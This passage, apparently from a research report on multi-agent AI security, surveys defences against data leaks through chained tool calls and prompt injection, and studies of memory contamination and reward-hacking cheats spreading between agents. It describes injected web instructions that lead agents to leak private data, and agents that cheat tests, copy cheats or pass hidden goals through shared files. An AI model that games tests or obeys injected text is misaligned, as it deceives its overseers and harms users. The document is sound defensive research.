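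If reviewers catch about half the errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.35, a test with two models would need about 500 wrong submissions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point improvement in the catch rate. Researchers would need to test several more pairs of models to show that the result wasn't peculiar to those two. In a further group of reviews, the executor's own model could receive an extra set of independent test results, to show whether better information improves a critic more than a different model does.

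## Can permitted tool calls combine into a forbidden result?

The rules in the date-parser policy apply to one call at a time, so they can refuse a call that is wrong in itself but can't stop a leak that several permitted calls produce together. To stop such a leak, a system has to track where its data came from and who may read it. In most tests so far, agents complete fewer tasks with this tracking in place.

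### Three permitted calls

Suppose the date parser fails on a private file of staff birthdays. Maria, the user, asks the executor to find the cause with the help of a date library's website, and to post a question on the library's public forum if it gets stuck. Her policy lets the executor read files in the workspace, fetch web pages and post on that forum. The executor then:

1. reads `birthdays.csv`;
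2. reads the library's help page;
3. posts a question on the forum.

Maria needs all three calls. But if the question includes a few rows of the file, the third call publishes her colleagues' birthdays. For that call, the enforcement point receives a permitted tool, a permitted destination and some text, but no information linking the text to the first call.

A careless agent might include the rows in its question as an example. Prompt injection makes this more likely, because the help page could contain hidden instructions to attach data to any question. Banning messages would prevent the leak, but it would also block the legitimate question. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same problem with email. If the system permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still put sensitive data in a plausible message.

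*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (83%) needed more than one tool. The testing program was designed to find such flaws, so the share among all vulnerabilities is probably lower.

### Labels that travel with the data

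Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and carries them along. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version developed at Microsoft:

1. When a tool reads something, the system labels it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. A second label lists who may read it.
2. When data is combined, so are the labels. The result is trusted only if every part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.
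3. Anything a model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.
4. Before each call, ordinary software compares the labels with the rules for that tool.

Two rules prevent most forbidden combinations of permitted tool calls. Under the trust rule, an agent may take a consequential action only if it bases the decision on trusted data. Under the reader rule, it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

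Suppose only Maria and her colleague Priya may read the birthdays. The three calls then go as follows:

| Call | Label on the result | Label on the agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| Read `birthdays.csv` | Trusted; Maria and Priya | Trusted; Maria and Priya |
| Read the help page | Untrusted; everyone | Untrusted; Maria and Priya |
| Post on the forum | – | Refused |

The post breaks both rules because untrusted text may have prompted it and anyone can read the forum. A message to Priya would satisfy the reader rule but not the trust rule.

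Some systems let an agent send data if either rule is satisfied. They are designed on the assumption that a decision based on trusted data reflects what the user wants, so the executor's post would go through if it had read only the birthdays. This would protect Maria from an attacker but not from the agent's own mistakes.

The tracker also has to cover less obvious ways of sending data, such as a web page request that carries private text in its address. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. Even then, the guarantee from Costa and colleagues covers only data that goes directly into a call, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent chose.

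### Merging the tools' policies in advance

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which Schneider and colleagues developed at Microsoft, can refuse a dangerous combination before the agent starts. Every tool comes with a policy, and DSCC merges the policies of all the tools in a session into the most restrictive set:

| Property | Merged value |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (public, internal, confidential or restricted) | The highest of any tool |
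| Ban on sending data outside | Applies if any tool has one |
| Each security control (allow, restrict or deny) | The strictest setting |
| Permitted parts of the network | Only those that every tool permits |
| Length of session | The shortest |

Adding a tool can only tighten the result. If the session's sensitivity is C and the new tool's is c, the merged value is max(C, c), which is never lower than C. A new tool also can't lengthen a list of shared network zones or raise a minimum. A reviewer who has approved a set of tools therefore needs to consider only what a new tool would change.

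DSCC has to merge the whole set, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

DSCC keeps a running label for the session that follows the same logic. Once the agent has read a confidential file, everything it does later counts as confidential. If the file is also barred from leaving the organisation, any attempt to use an outbound tool ends the session.

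Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools:

| | Default mode | Lenient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs refused | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
| Groups of three refused | 535 of 560 (95.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

In the default mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. The lenient mode drops that condition but still keeps non-public data away from outbound tools.

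These percentages measure the share of combinations refused, not the share of attacks caught. They depend on how the catalogue classifies its tools, and nobody measured how much legitimate work the refusals would prevent, which could be a lot. The catalogue rates the file reader as confidential and web search as outbound, so both modes refuse any session that includes the two. Maria's executor couldn't start, and neither could an ordinary coding agent that reads files and searches the web. The email tool can't be combined with any other policy.

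The running label was tested only on three worked examples. In the harmless one, an agent reads public documents, queries a product database and posts a summary to Slack. The merging step, under the catalogue's own policies, would have refused all three sessions before they began, including the harmless one. The examples illustrate how the running label works but don't show that the two steps work well together.

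### What a refused call reveals

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which tracks trust more finely than a single label for a whole session. ARM keeps a graph in which each tool call, each result and each field within a result is a node, with arrows showing what fed into what. It treats a call as only as trustworthy as the least trusted data upstream of it.

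The graph also includes refused calls. If the executor requests a file named `redundancies.csv` and receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the error reveals that the file exists, and the executor could mention this on the forum without having read the file. A tracker that follows only successful results would not label this information. ARM links each refusal to the next call and blocks that next call.

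Chinaei tested ARM against a simple "flat" tracker, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session:

| Scenario | Why the flat tracker missed it |
|---|---|
| A message reveals that a protected file exists | The refused call returned no data |
| Text from an untrusted email passes through a formatting tool before the agent sends it | It checked only the latest source |
| A contact record has a trusted name but an untrusted address | It treated the record as one item |

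ARM blocked all three and took less than a millisecond per decision. But three hand-built scenarios are not a benchmark, and Chinaei designed each one to make a particular feature of ARM decisive. Chinaei also made the flat tracker deliberately weak. The system from Costa and colleagues carries labels through tools and labels fields separately, so it should catch the second and third scenarios too.

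Chinaei didn't measure false alarms, and they could be severe. The published algorithm blocks any call that directly follows a refusal and counts the blocked call as a new refusal, so one refusal could block every later call.

Less informative refusals might be an easier remedy. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, to avoid revealing anything about protected records. For files, the system would also have to give the same answer whether or not the file exists. However, agents in the LEANGUARD tests completed fewer tasks when the guard didn't explain its refusals.

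### Planning without reading untrusted text

An ordinary agent reads every tool result, so one web page makes its whole context untrusted. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by splitting the agent in two. A planning model chooses the tool calls without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before any tool runs. For Maria's request, it might write:

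```python
rows = read_file("birthdays.csv")
page = read_web(help_page)
question = quarantined_model("Write a question about this error",
                             rows, page)
post_to_forum(question)
```

Hidden text on the help page can't add another call, because the program is already written, but it can still affect the wording of `question`. An interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks the tags before each call. Here `question` inherits the restrictions on `rows`, so the interpreter refuses to post it. If the planner leaves `rows` out of the third step, the post can go ahead.

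Papers differ on how much CaMeL affects task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

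Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in teams of agents with five models. They measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, and task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks. They switched off the rules about tags, so the results show the effect of the separation alone:

| | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
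|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, all five models | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | −14.3 points |

The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. One agent included text from a tool result in its instructions to a second agent, which trusted those instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a successor, Multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data separately and does not allow them to be mixed.

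With no defence, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 of these attacks and Claude Fable 5 withstood 98.5%, while 36.1% succeeded against the much older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every leading model tested. For the best models, then, the main reason to use CaMeL is its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet, though it lowers task completion by about 14 points.

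FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would restrict what the planner may do next. The planner can still choose to look, and then has to accept the label. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, also now very old. The last five columns show the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the final one weights each setting by its number of tasks:

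| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 152 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 82 |
| Ordinary, rules enforced | 0 | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 41 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 52 |

The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding the data recovered some of the lost work. Without the rules, FIDES let through 21 attacks because the planner could read the hidden text.

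The zeros also depend on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers reviewed and reclassified. One reason they give for reclassifying attacks is that some only altered text, without breaking a rule. A hostile email can therefore still spoil a summary, even if it can't send it elsewhere.

### When labels accumulate

The main objection to all these systems is that labels can only become more restrictive. After an hour of reading emails and web pages, an agent's context may be so restricted that the agent can't do anything useful. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that many of these methods are slow, and calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. In the ToolFence tests described earlier, tasks took 13 times as long with CaMeL as with no defence.

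Part of the loss comes from the rules themselves. In 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the agent has to read data before it can decide what to do, such as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. Strict rules forbid this if the file is untrusted. A perfect planner could still complete the other 77 tasks, or 79%. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 52%, so more than half of the shortfall came from the model's trouble with hidden data. That part should shrink as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

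**Declassification** relaxes a label under controlled conditions. FIDES can make the quarantined model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If Maria asks for a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner needs only one bit to decide whether to create the entry. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't put an instruction in it. For the forum question, the quarantined model could pick the failing date format from a list of eight, which would reveal at most three bits about the birthdays. A policy should also limit the number of such answers, since 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

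**Human approval** lets a person overrule a refusal. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made labels look too costly by comparing them with agents that never ask permission. Many real agents ask before every consequential action, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and rules, so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were:

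| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If an email lists ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, Prudentia will treat that instruction as trusted in all later calls. Prudentia has no equivalent for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the message and recipient.

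The researchers ran these tests without human users and assumed that users would approve every action in a successful run and stop every attack. Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that real users are far less reliable, so the table shows only how often each agent would interrupt someone.

**Narrower tasks** keep incompatible data apart. Maria could use one session to read the help page and post a question, and another, with no web access, to test the parser on the birthdays. Schneider and colleagues recommend splitting long chains this way. Labels have to carry over between sessions, or an agent could remove them by saving the birthdays to a new file and opening it in the next session. DSCC can start a session with its input's sensitivity already set.

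Schneider and colleagues also defend strictness, arguing that an organisation can correct a rule that blocks good work but can't take back a leak. The argument is good for payroll data but weaker for a coding agent whose file reader counts as confidential even when it reads a public file.

### Could a critic catch the chain instead?

A critic that reads the whole plan could notice that it includes opening a private file and later posting on a public forum. The critic could also judge whether the post needs anything from the file, which labels can't do.

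However, the plan doesn't show what the help page contains. An ordinary agent chooses its next step after reading the page, so an injected instruction can change the plan after the critic has approved it. A critic that reviews every call would see the change, but the same instruction could mislead the critic if it also reads the page. Plan review suits CaMeL best because its program is fixed before any untrusted text arrives.

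In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested a model judge on plans for routine-sounding business requests. Every step in these plans looked acceptable, but the combined result could break company policy. The judge, together with some label rules, detected all ten confirmed violations among 14 plans and raised no false alarms on harmless plans. But a plan counted as a confirmed violation only if the judge had flagged it, so the judge could not have missed a confirmed violation. If the other four plans were also violations, the detection rate was 71%.

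Critics may be more useful for deciding which flows flagged by labels are real. An agent that reads a web page and then writes a report will trigger a simple label rule even if nothing harmful passed from the page to the report. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditor that compares the meaning of the two texts and, if necessary, checks whether the agent would have acted the same way without the page. On 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. It works from logs after the run, so it can detect leaks but not prevent them. Cai and colleagues also found that strong models worked well as second-stage reviewers of the flows the auditor flagged, but not as replacements for tracking.

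The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a similar combination before the call. Ordinary code tracks which private records the agent has accessed and intercepts every attempt to write or share. A checker then compares the outgoing text with those records and can catch paraphrases. A misled agent can't skip the checker because the code decides when to run it.

A fair test of whether critics could replace labels would give the same agent and tasks to five arrangements:

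- rules on single calls;
- labels;
- a critic that reads the plan before the first call;
- a critic that reads every call and the ones before it;
- labels, with a critic to review the calls they flag.

Each task should have two versions that use the same sequence of tools, with only one producing a message that reveals something from the private file, whether by copying, paraphrasing or hinting at it. Half of the web pages should contain injected instructions, written by people who know how the critic works and can revise their attempts. The researchers should plant invented facts in the private files and have people check the messages for those facts, so that no critic under test helps decide what counts as a leak.

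The test would need several hundred harmful chains. If a critic stops all of n independent attempts, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing a miss rate below 1% would take 300 attempts with no misses. The harmless versions would show how much legitimate work each arrangement blocks. A critic that met the 1% standard and blocked less legitimate work than the labels could replace them for attacks like those tested. If the critic failed mainly on pages with injected instructions, it would be safer to use it only on calls the labels had already flagged, with no power to approve a call that breaks a firm rule.

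## How errors and cheating spread through shared state

Labeling web pages as untrusted does little to protect an agent from its own team's mistakes. Agents build on each other's code, plans and notes, so one agent's error can carry over into another's work. Reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automatic test without doing the task the test was meant to measure, can spread the same way.

### Who writes and who reads

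Agents share state through five main channels:

| Channel | Who writes | Who reads | What the system usually records about the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Executors | Critics and later executors | The author of each change, but not what the author copied |
| Plans | The planner | Executors and plan critics | The planner, but not the text that shaped the plan |
| Memory | Any agent, often by summarising | Agents in later sessions, sometimes working for other users | Often nothing, once a summary replaces the original |
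| Messages | Any agent | Teammates | The sender, but not the sender's sources |
| Configuration and skill files | Developers, users and sometimes agents | Every agent that starts work in the project | The author, if the project uses version control |

A skill file contains reusable instructions for one kind of job.

Memory has the most varied sources. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists user input, retrieved documents, observations, tool outputs, feedback, an agent's own reflections and messages from other agents. Suppose the executor in the date-parser example misreads a failed test and saves the note "this project puts the month first". An agent that reads the note a week later can't tell whether the claim came from the bug report or from a guess.

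Agents that lose access to one shared channel may switch to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents left goals in memory for later agents to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

Stored text also lets an attacker delay an attack. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), an attacker plants hostile text in one session, and it takes effect when a user later makes an unrelated request. Agents that usually resisted attacks within a single request were still vulnerable to this delayed attack. Skill files were more vulnerable than memory or the session's history.

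### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause errors even if everyone who writes to it is honest and correct. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A second user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number.

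The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, all reasonable for the original user, and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without it. The agent ran on GPT-4o. They then tried a cleaning step, in which a model rewrites each exchange before storage to remove personal conventions. The figures are the share of later runs that the stored convention changed:

| Data | What the agent stores | No cleaning | With cleaning |
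|---|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | Conversation | 57% | 6% |
| eICU (hospital records) | Questions, notes and code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III (hospital records) | Questions, notes and code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well on conversation but much less well on the hospital data, because it removed conventions from the text but left them in the stored code. An agent that copied an old query also copied its rounding rule or date range. Conventions that shaped a whole query, such as the order of its steps, were the hardest to remove.

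These rates show that an agent is unlikely to notice when an earlier convention conflicts with a later task. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers instead of visible errors, so a user would have had no warning. The rates don't measure how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conventions that would conflict with the later tasks.

Contamination can also grow along a chain of agents. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences and instructions in agent systems. The contamination rate rose from 40% to 75% along a chain of planner, executor, specialist and validator, even though the validator is a critic. The models are mostly old, and Wang has withdrawn several other statistics from the study because the original records no longer support them.

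### Agents that learned to cheat

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether cheating that one agent learned in training can spread to agents without that training. The researchers first trained small open models on documents about the testing environment. They then rewarded the models for passing a test program with known weaknesses, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a reward. Two of the resulting models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, became the sources of cheating.

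The targets were 14 models without this training. Each target received three, five or ten of a source's submissions for other problems, with a note that they had passed the team's automatic grader. It then wrote its own solution to one of 163 competition problems. The researchers counted a submission as cheating only if it contained a known cheat, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one. They inspected 400 of the submissions counted as cheating by hand and confirmed them all.

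Here are the percentages of submissions in which some of the targets cheated:

| Target | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
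| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Given three examples from the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%. Targets copied the Gemma source less often, probably because its cheat looked unrelated to the task, while the Qwen source's cheat resembled ordinary project code.

A model may have a low cheating rate because it refuses to cheat or because it can't work out how. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate probably isn't due to inability. But it sometimes cheated after its first attempt failed, when it received the error output and could try again for up to eight rounds. It did so in 14.5% of these cases after seeing three examples from the Qwen source, and in 24.9% after seeing ten. A safety test that covers only first attempts would miss this cheating.

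Cheating also spread through a shared memory that listed both agents' past submissions and test results. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7% of its submissions when it shared a memory with the Qwen source, and GPT-5.5 cheated in none.

The code became more persuasive as it moved from agent to agent. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which only the first agent saw the original source and each later agent learned from the previous one's passing submissions. On hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro increasingly added comments that justified the cheat. Qwen3-235B cheated 15.6% of the time when given ten examples from the original Gemma source, and 87.1% of the time when given ten from the sixth Gemini agent in the chain.

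### Cheating through plans

The two sources had learned to cheat as coders, but they also cheated when the researchers used them as planners. About 72% of the Qwen source's plans told the coder to cheat. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the coder cheated at least once while working from its plans:

| Coder | One attempt | Up to 16 attempts, same plan | Up to 16 attempts, plan revised after each failure |
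|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With an ordinary planner, no coder cheated on more than 1% of problems. These results exclude GPT-5.5 because filters on its API prevented a large test.

Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied a cheat from code, but it cheated at the highest rate of all 13 coders when a plan told it to. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A model's resistance in one channel is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in another, so developers need to test each channel their system uses.

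Cheating should be easier to detect in the plans than in the code. The aim of getting round the tests was explicit in 99% of the Qwen source's cheating plans, so a critic that reads plans would have had clear evidence. But 31% of the Gemma source's cheating plans were disguised as legitimate steps.

Cheating can also affect a team whose other members never copy it. When an agent assigned each problem to one of four coders, several models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of that coder, because its record of passed tests looked better. In another test, an agent combined four candidate solutions into one. When the cheating candidate was the only one that had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in 23% of cases with the Qwen source and 43% with the Gemma source. When an honest candidate had also passed, it almost never delivered a cheat.

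### When cheating grows and when it fades

Hu and colleagues also derive a propagation factor, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = kθ / u

- k is the number of earlier submissions each agent sees.
- θ is the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of those k submissions is a cheat.
- u is the probability that an agent's submission passes the test when none of the k is a cheat.

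To derive the formula, suppose a small share x of passing submissions are cheats. An agent that sees k passing submissions has about a kx chance of seeing a cheat, and if it sees one, it cheats with probability θ. It therefore cheats with probability about kxθ and passes honestly with probability about u. Cheats then make up about kxθ/u of the next agent's examples, which is R times x. Cheating grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

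Take k = 5 and θ = 0.1:

| Honest pass rate u | R | Share of cheats after five handovers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25 | About 3% |
| 0.8 | 5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.625 | About 0.1% |

The agents have the same tendency to cheat in both rows. Cheating spreads in the first row because the problems are harder, so fewer solutions pass honestly and cheats make up a larger share of the passes.

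The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Each agent's examples are a random and independent selection from the previous agent's passing submissions.
- An agent's behaviour depends only on how many of its examples are cheats, and doesn't change along the chain.
- No agent cheats unless it has seen a cheat.
- Cheats are still rare. Even with R below 1, cheating can grow if it starts from a large share.

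The second assumption often fails because the code's comments change. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the researchers estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheated example contained a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. In the actual chains, cheating rose sharply as justifications became common.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to mix correct solutions into the submissions that could be passed along. The researchers predicted that cheating would stop growing once these made up about 53% of the candidates. When they tested this, cheating grew when none were added, persisted at 36%, and faded at 53% and 69%.

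### What critics did about it

A critic between two agents changes the factor to

R × (share of cheats accepted / share of other passing work accepted).

With R at 1.25, a critic stops the growth if it accepts cheats less than 80% as often as other passing work. This requirement is modest, but not every critic would meet it. In the BOBA-Bench reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong code and 92.2% of correct code. If it accepted cheats as often as wrong code, R would be 1.25 × 0.77 / 0.922 = 1.04, and cheating would still grow, but slowly.

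Hu and colleagues tested self-review and separate critics on coders that worked from the Qwen source's plans. In self-review, the coder checked whether its own program really solved the problem and could rewrite it. This reduced cheating in every model, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate critics blocked most of the cheats, and several let through almost none when the coder could revise its work after a rejection.

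Most critics accepted more cheats when they were told that the program had passed its tests. The coder had cheated those tests, so the pass was misleading. Official test results made reviewers much more accurate in the study by Guo and colleagues, but the tests in that study were sound. A critic needs results from a test that the executor couldn't influence.

Even the critics that let through almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions. On hard problems this does extra harm, because each genuine solution a critic rejects raises the proportion of cheats among those it accepts.

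### Ordinary agents that copy a cheat

The agents in the Meta study learned to cheat from a source trained to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used only standard models, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the methods and predictions before each one.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Agents were instructed not to cheat and to report if the task was impossible. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

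When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The first-round cheating violates the propagation formula's assumption that agents cheat only after seeing a cheat.

When the team's record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models also copied a single accepted cheat. The cheating rate of gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and that of gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

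In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing it. So even a critic that judges almost perfectly can fail to keep cheating from spreading if other agents can read the code it rejected. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected code from the record would stop the copying.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record had no labels, a chat message in which an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

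Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from planted honest agents held the share at 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

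Agents had no honest way to pass the problems, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. The two studies also differ on which models seem safe. In the Meta study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats readily and GPT-5.5 rarely did on a first attempt. In Vaid's, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied them and gpt-5.6-luna nearly always did. The studies tested different models on different tasks, so the results don't support a ranking of companies.

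### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Most useful against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded origin | Hostile text that prompts a sensitive action | Honest mistakes by trusted colleagues |
| Separate memories | One user's habits affecting another | Errors within one memory |
| Checks before writing | False facts and conventions stated in text | Conventions inside code, and cheats that fool the check |
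| Expiry | Outdated entries | Copies and summaries made before the deletion |

**Recorded origin** extends the labels on tool results to stored text. Agents often save summaries, and a summary can keep a hostile instruction but omit that it came from a web page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the platform, instead of the model, record each entry's source, trust level and history of changes. *MemLineage* (2026) signs every entry cryptographically and records which entries a model derived from which. Its software refuses a sensitive action if the agent's context includes an entry derived too directly from outside text.

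This wouldn't catch the hospital convention, because it came from a trusted user. To prevent its misuse, the record would have to state whose convention it was and which task it applied to, and software would have to enforce that limit. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled each stored preference with its owner and told the agent which user it was serving. Agents sometimes applied other people's preferences even though they were instructed not to.

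Separate memories prevent this because the agent never sees other users' entries. Handing the work to a new agent also helps reduce cheating. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Separating agents limits the spread of an attack but doesn't protect the agent attacked first. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), one model call chose the actions of two robots, and an instruction planted in one robot's observations also affected the other. Using a separate call for each robot stopped this spread, but each robot still obeyed instructions planted in its own observations. The tests had only five runs per condition.

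**Checks before writing** can work very well when the errors concern plain facts. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tests a filter that decides what an agent may store. Without the filter, half of the stored facts were wrong throughout 100 turns, and the agent's answers scored 0.45 out of 1. With it, fewer than 3% were wrong by turn 90, and the answers scored 0.88. The benchmark supplied the false facts, and real conversations rarely have such clear right and wrong answers.

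For code, Vaid recommends marking a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. But a strict check can leave agents with too little to learn from. When Hu, Zhao and colleagues let agents store only nearly perfect attempts at web tasks, instead of all those that were at least half right, agents with separate memories scored about 2.6 percentage points lower.

**Expiry** has the least evidence behind it. Wang found that only some bad entries fade as newer text accumulates. On Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected every run after ten turns, while the share of runs showing a planted sign-off style fell from 90% to 10%. A system therefore has to delete bad entries and anything derived from them, which requires a record of what came from each entry.

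A time limit would also remove entries that are still correct after a month, such as the rule that a project puts the day first in dates. Revising the memory may be better than deleting entries by age. In a coding test by Hu, Zhao and colleagues, a shared memory that a model could edit led to better code than one that only grew. The edited memory had between 1 and 40 entries, while the other had more than 460.

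The defences cover different failures, so a system may need several. For a coding team, the most urgent are running hidden tests before accepting code and removing rejected code from the shared record. For an agent that serves many users, the most urgent is keeping each user's preferences separate.

### Does isolation cost more than it saves?

Isolation takes away useful experience along with the errors, just as dividing a job takes away the benefits of a full shared context. Hu, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on web tasks. Their system shares general procedures between users but looks up preferences only in the user's own memory. These are the gains from sharing with Qwen 3.6-27B:

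| Tasks for which the user's own memory covered the same website | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

Sharing therefore helps newcomers and people with unusual tasks, but not users whose own memory already covers the work. The gain also depends on the quality of what agents share. Replacing human demonstrations with agents' own attempts lowered success by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it.

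Sharing is worthwhile if

g > b × c,

where g is the gain from other users' experience, b is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieves something that doesn't apply, and c is the chance that this spoils the result. With a gain of 4.1 points and the 60% contamination rate from the hospital data, isolation is better once b exceeds 0.041 / 0.60, or about 7% of tasks. With the 6% rate from cleaned conversations, the limit rises to 68%. If a silent wrong answer does twice as much harm as an unfinished task, both limits halve. These figures combine different models and tasks, so they only illustrate the calculation.

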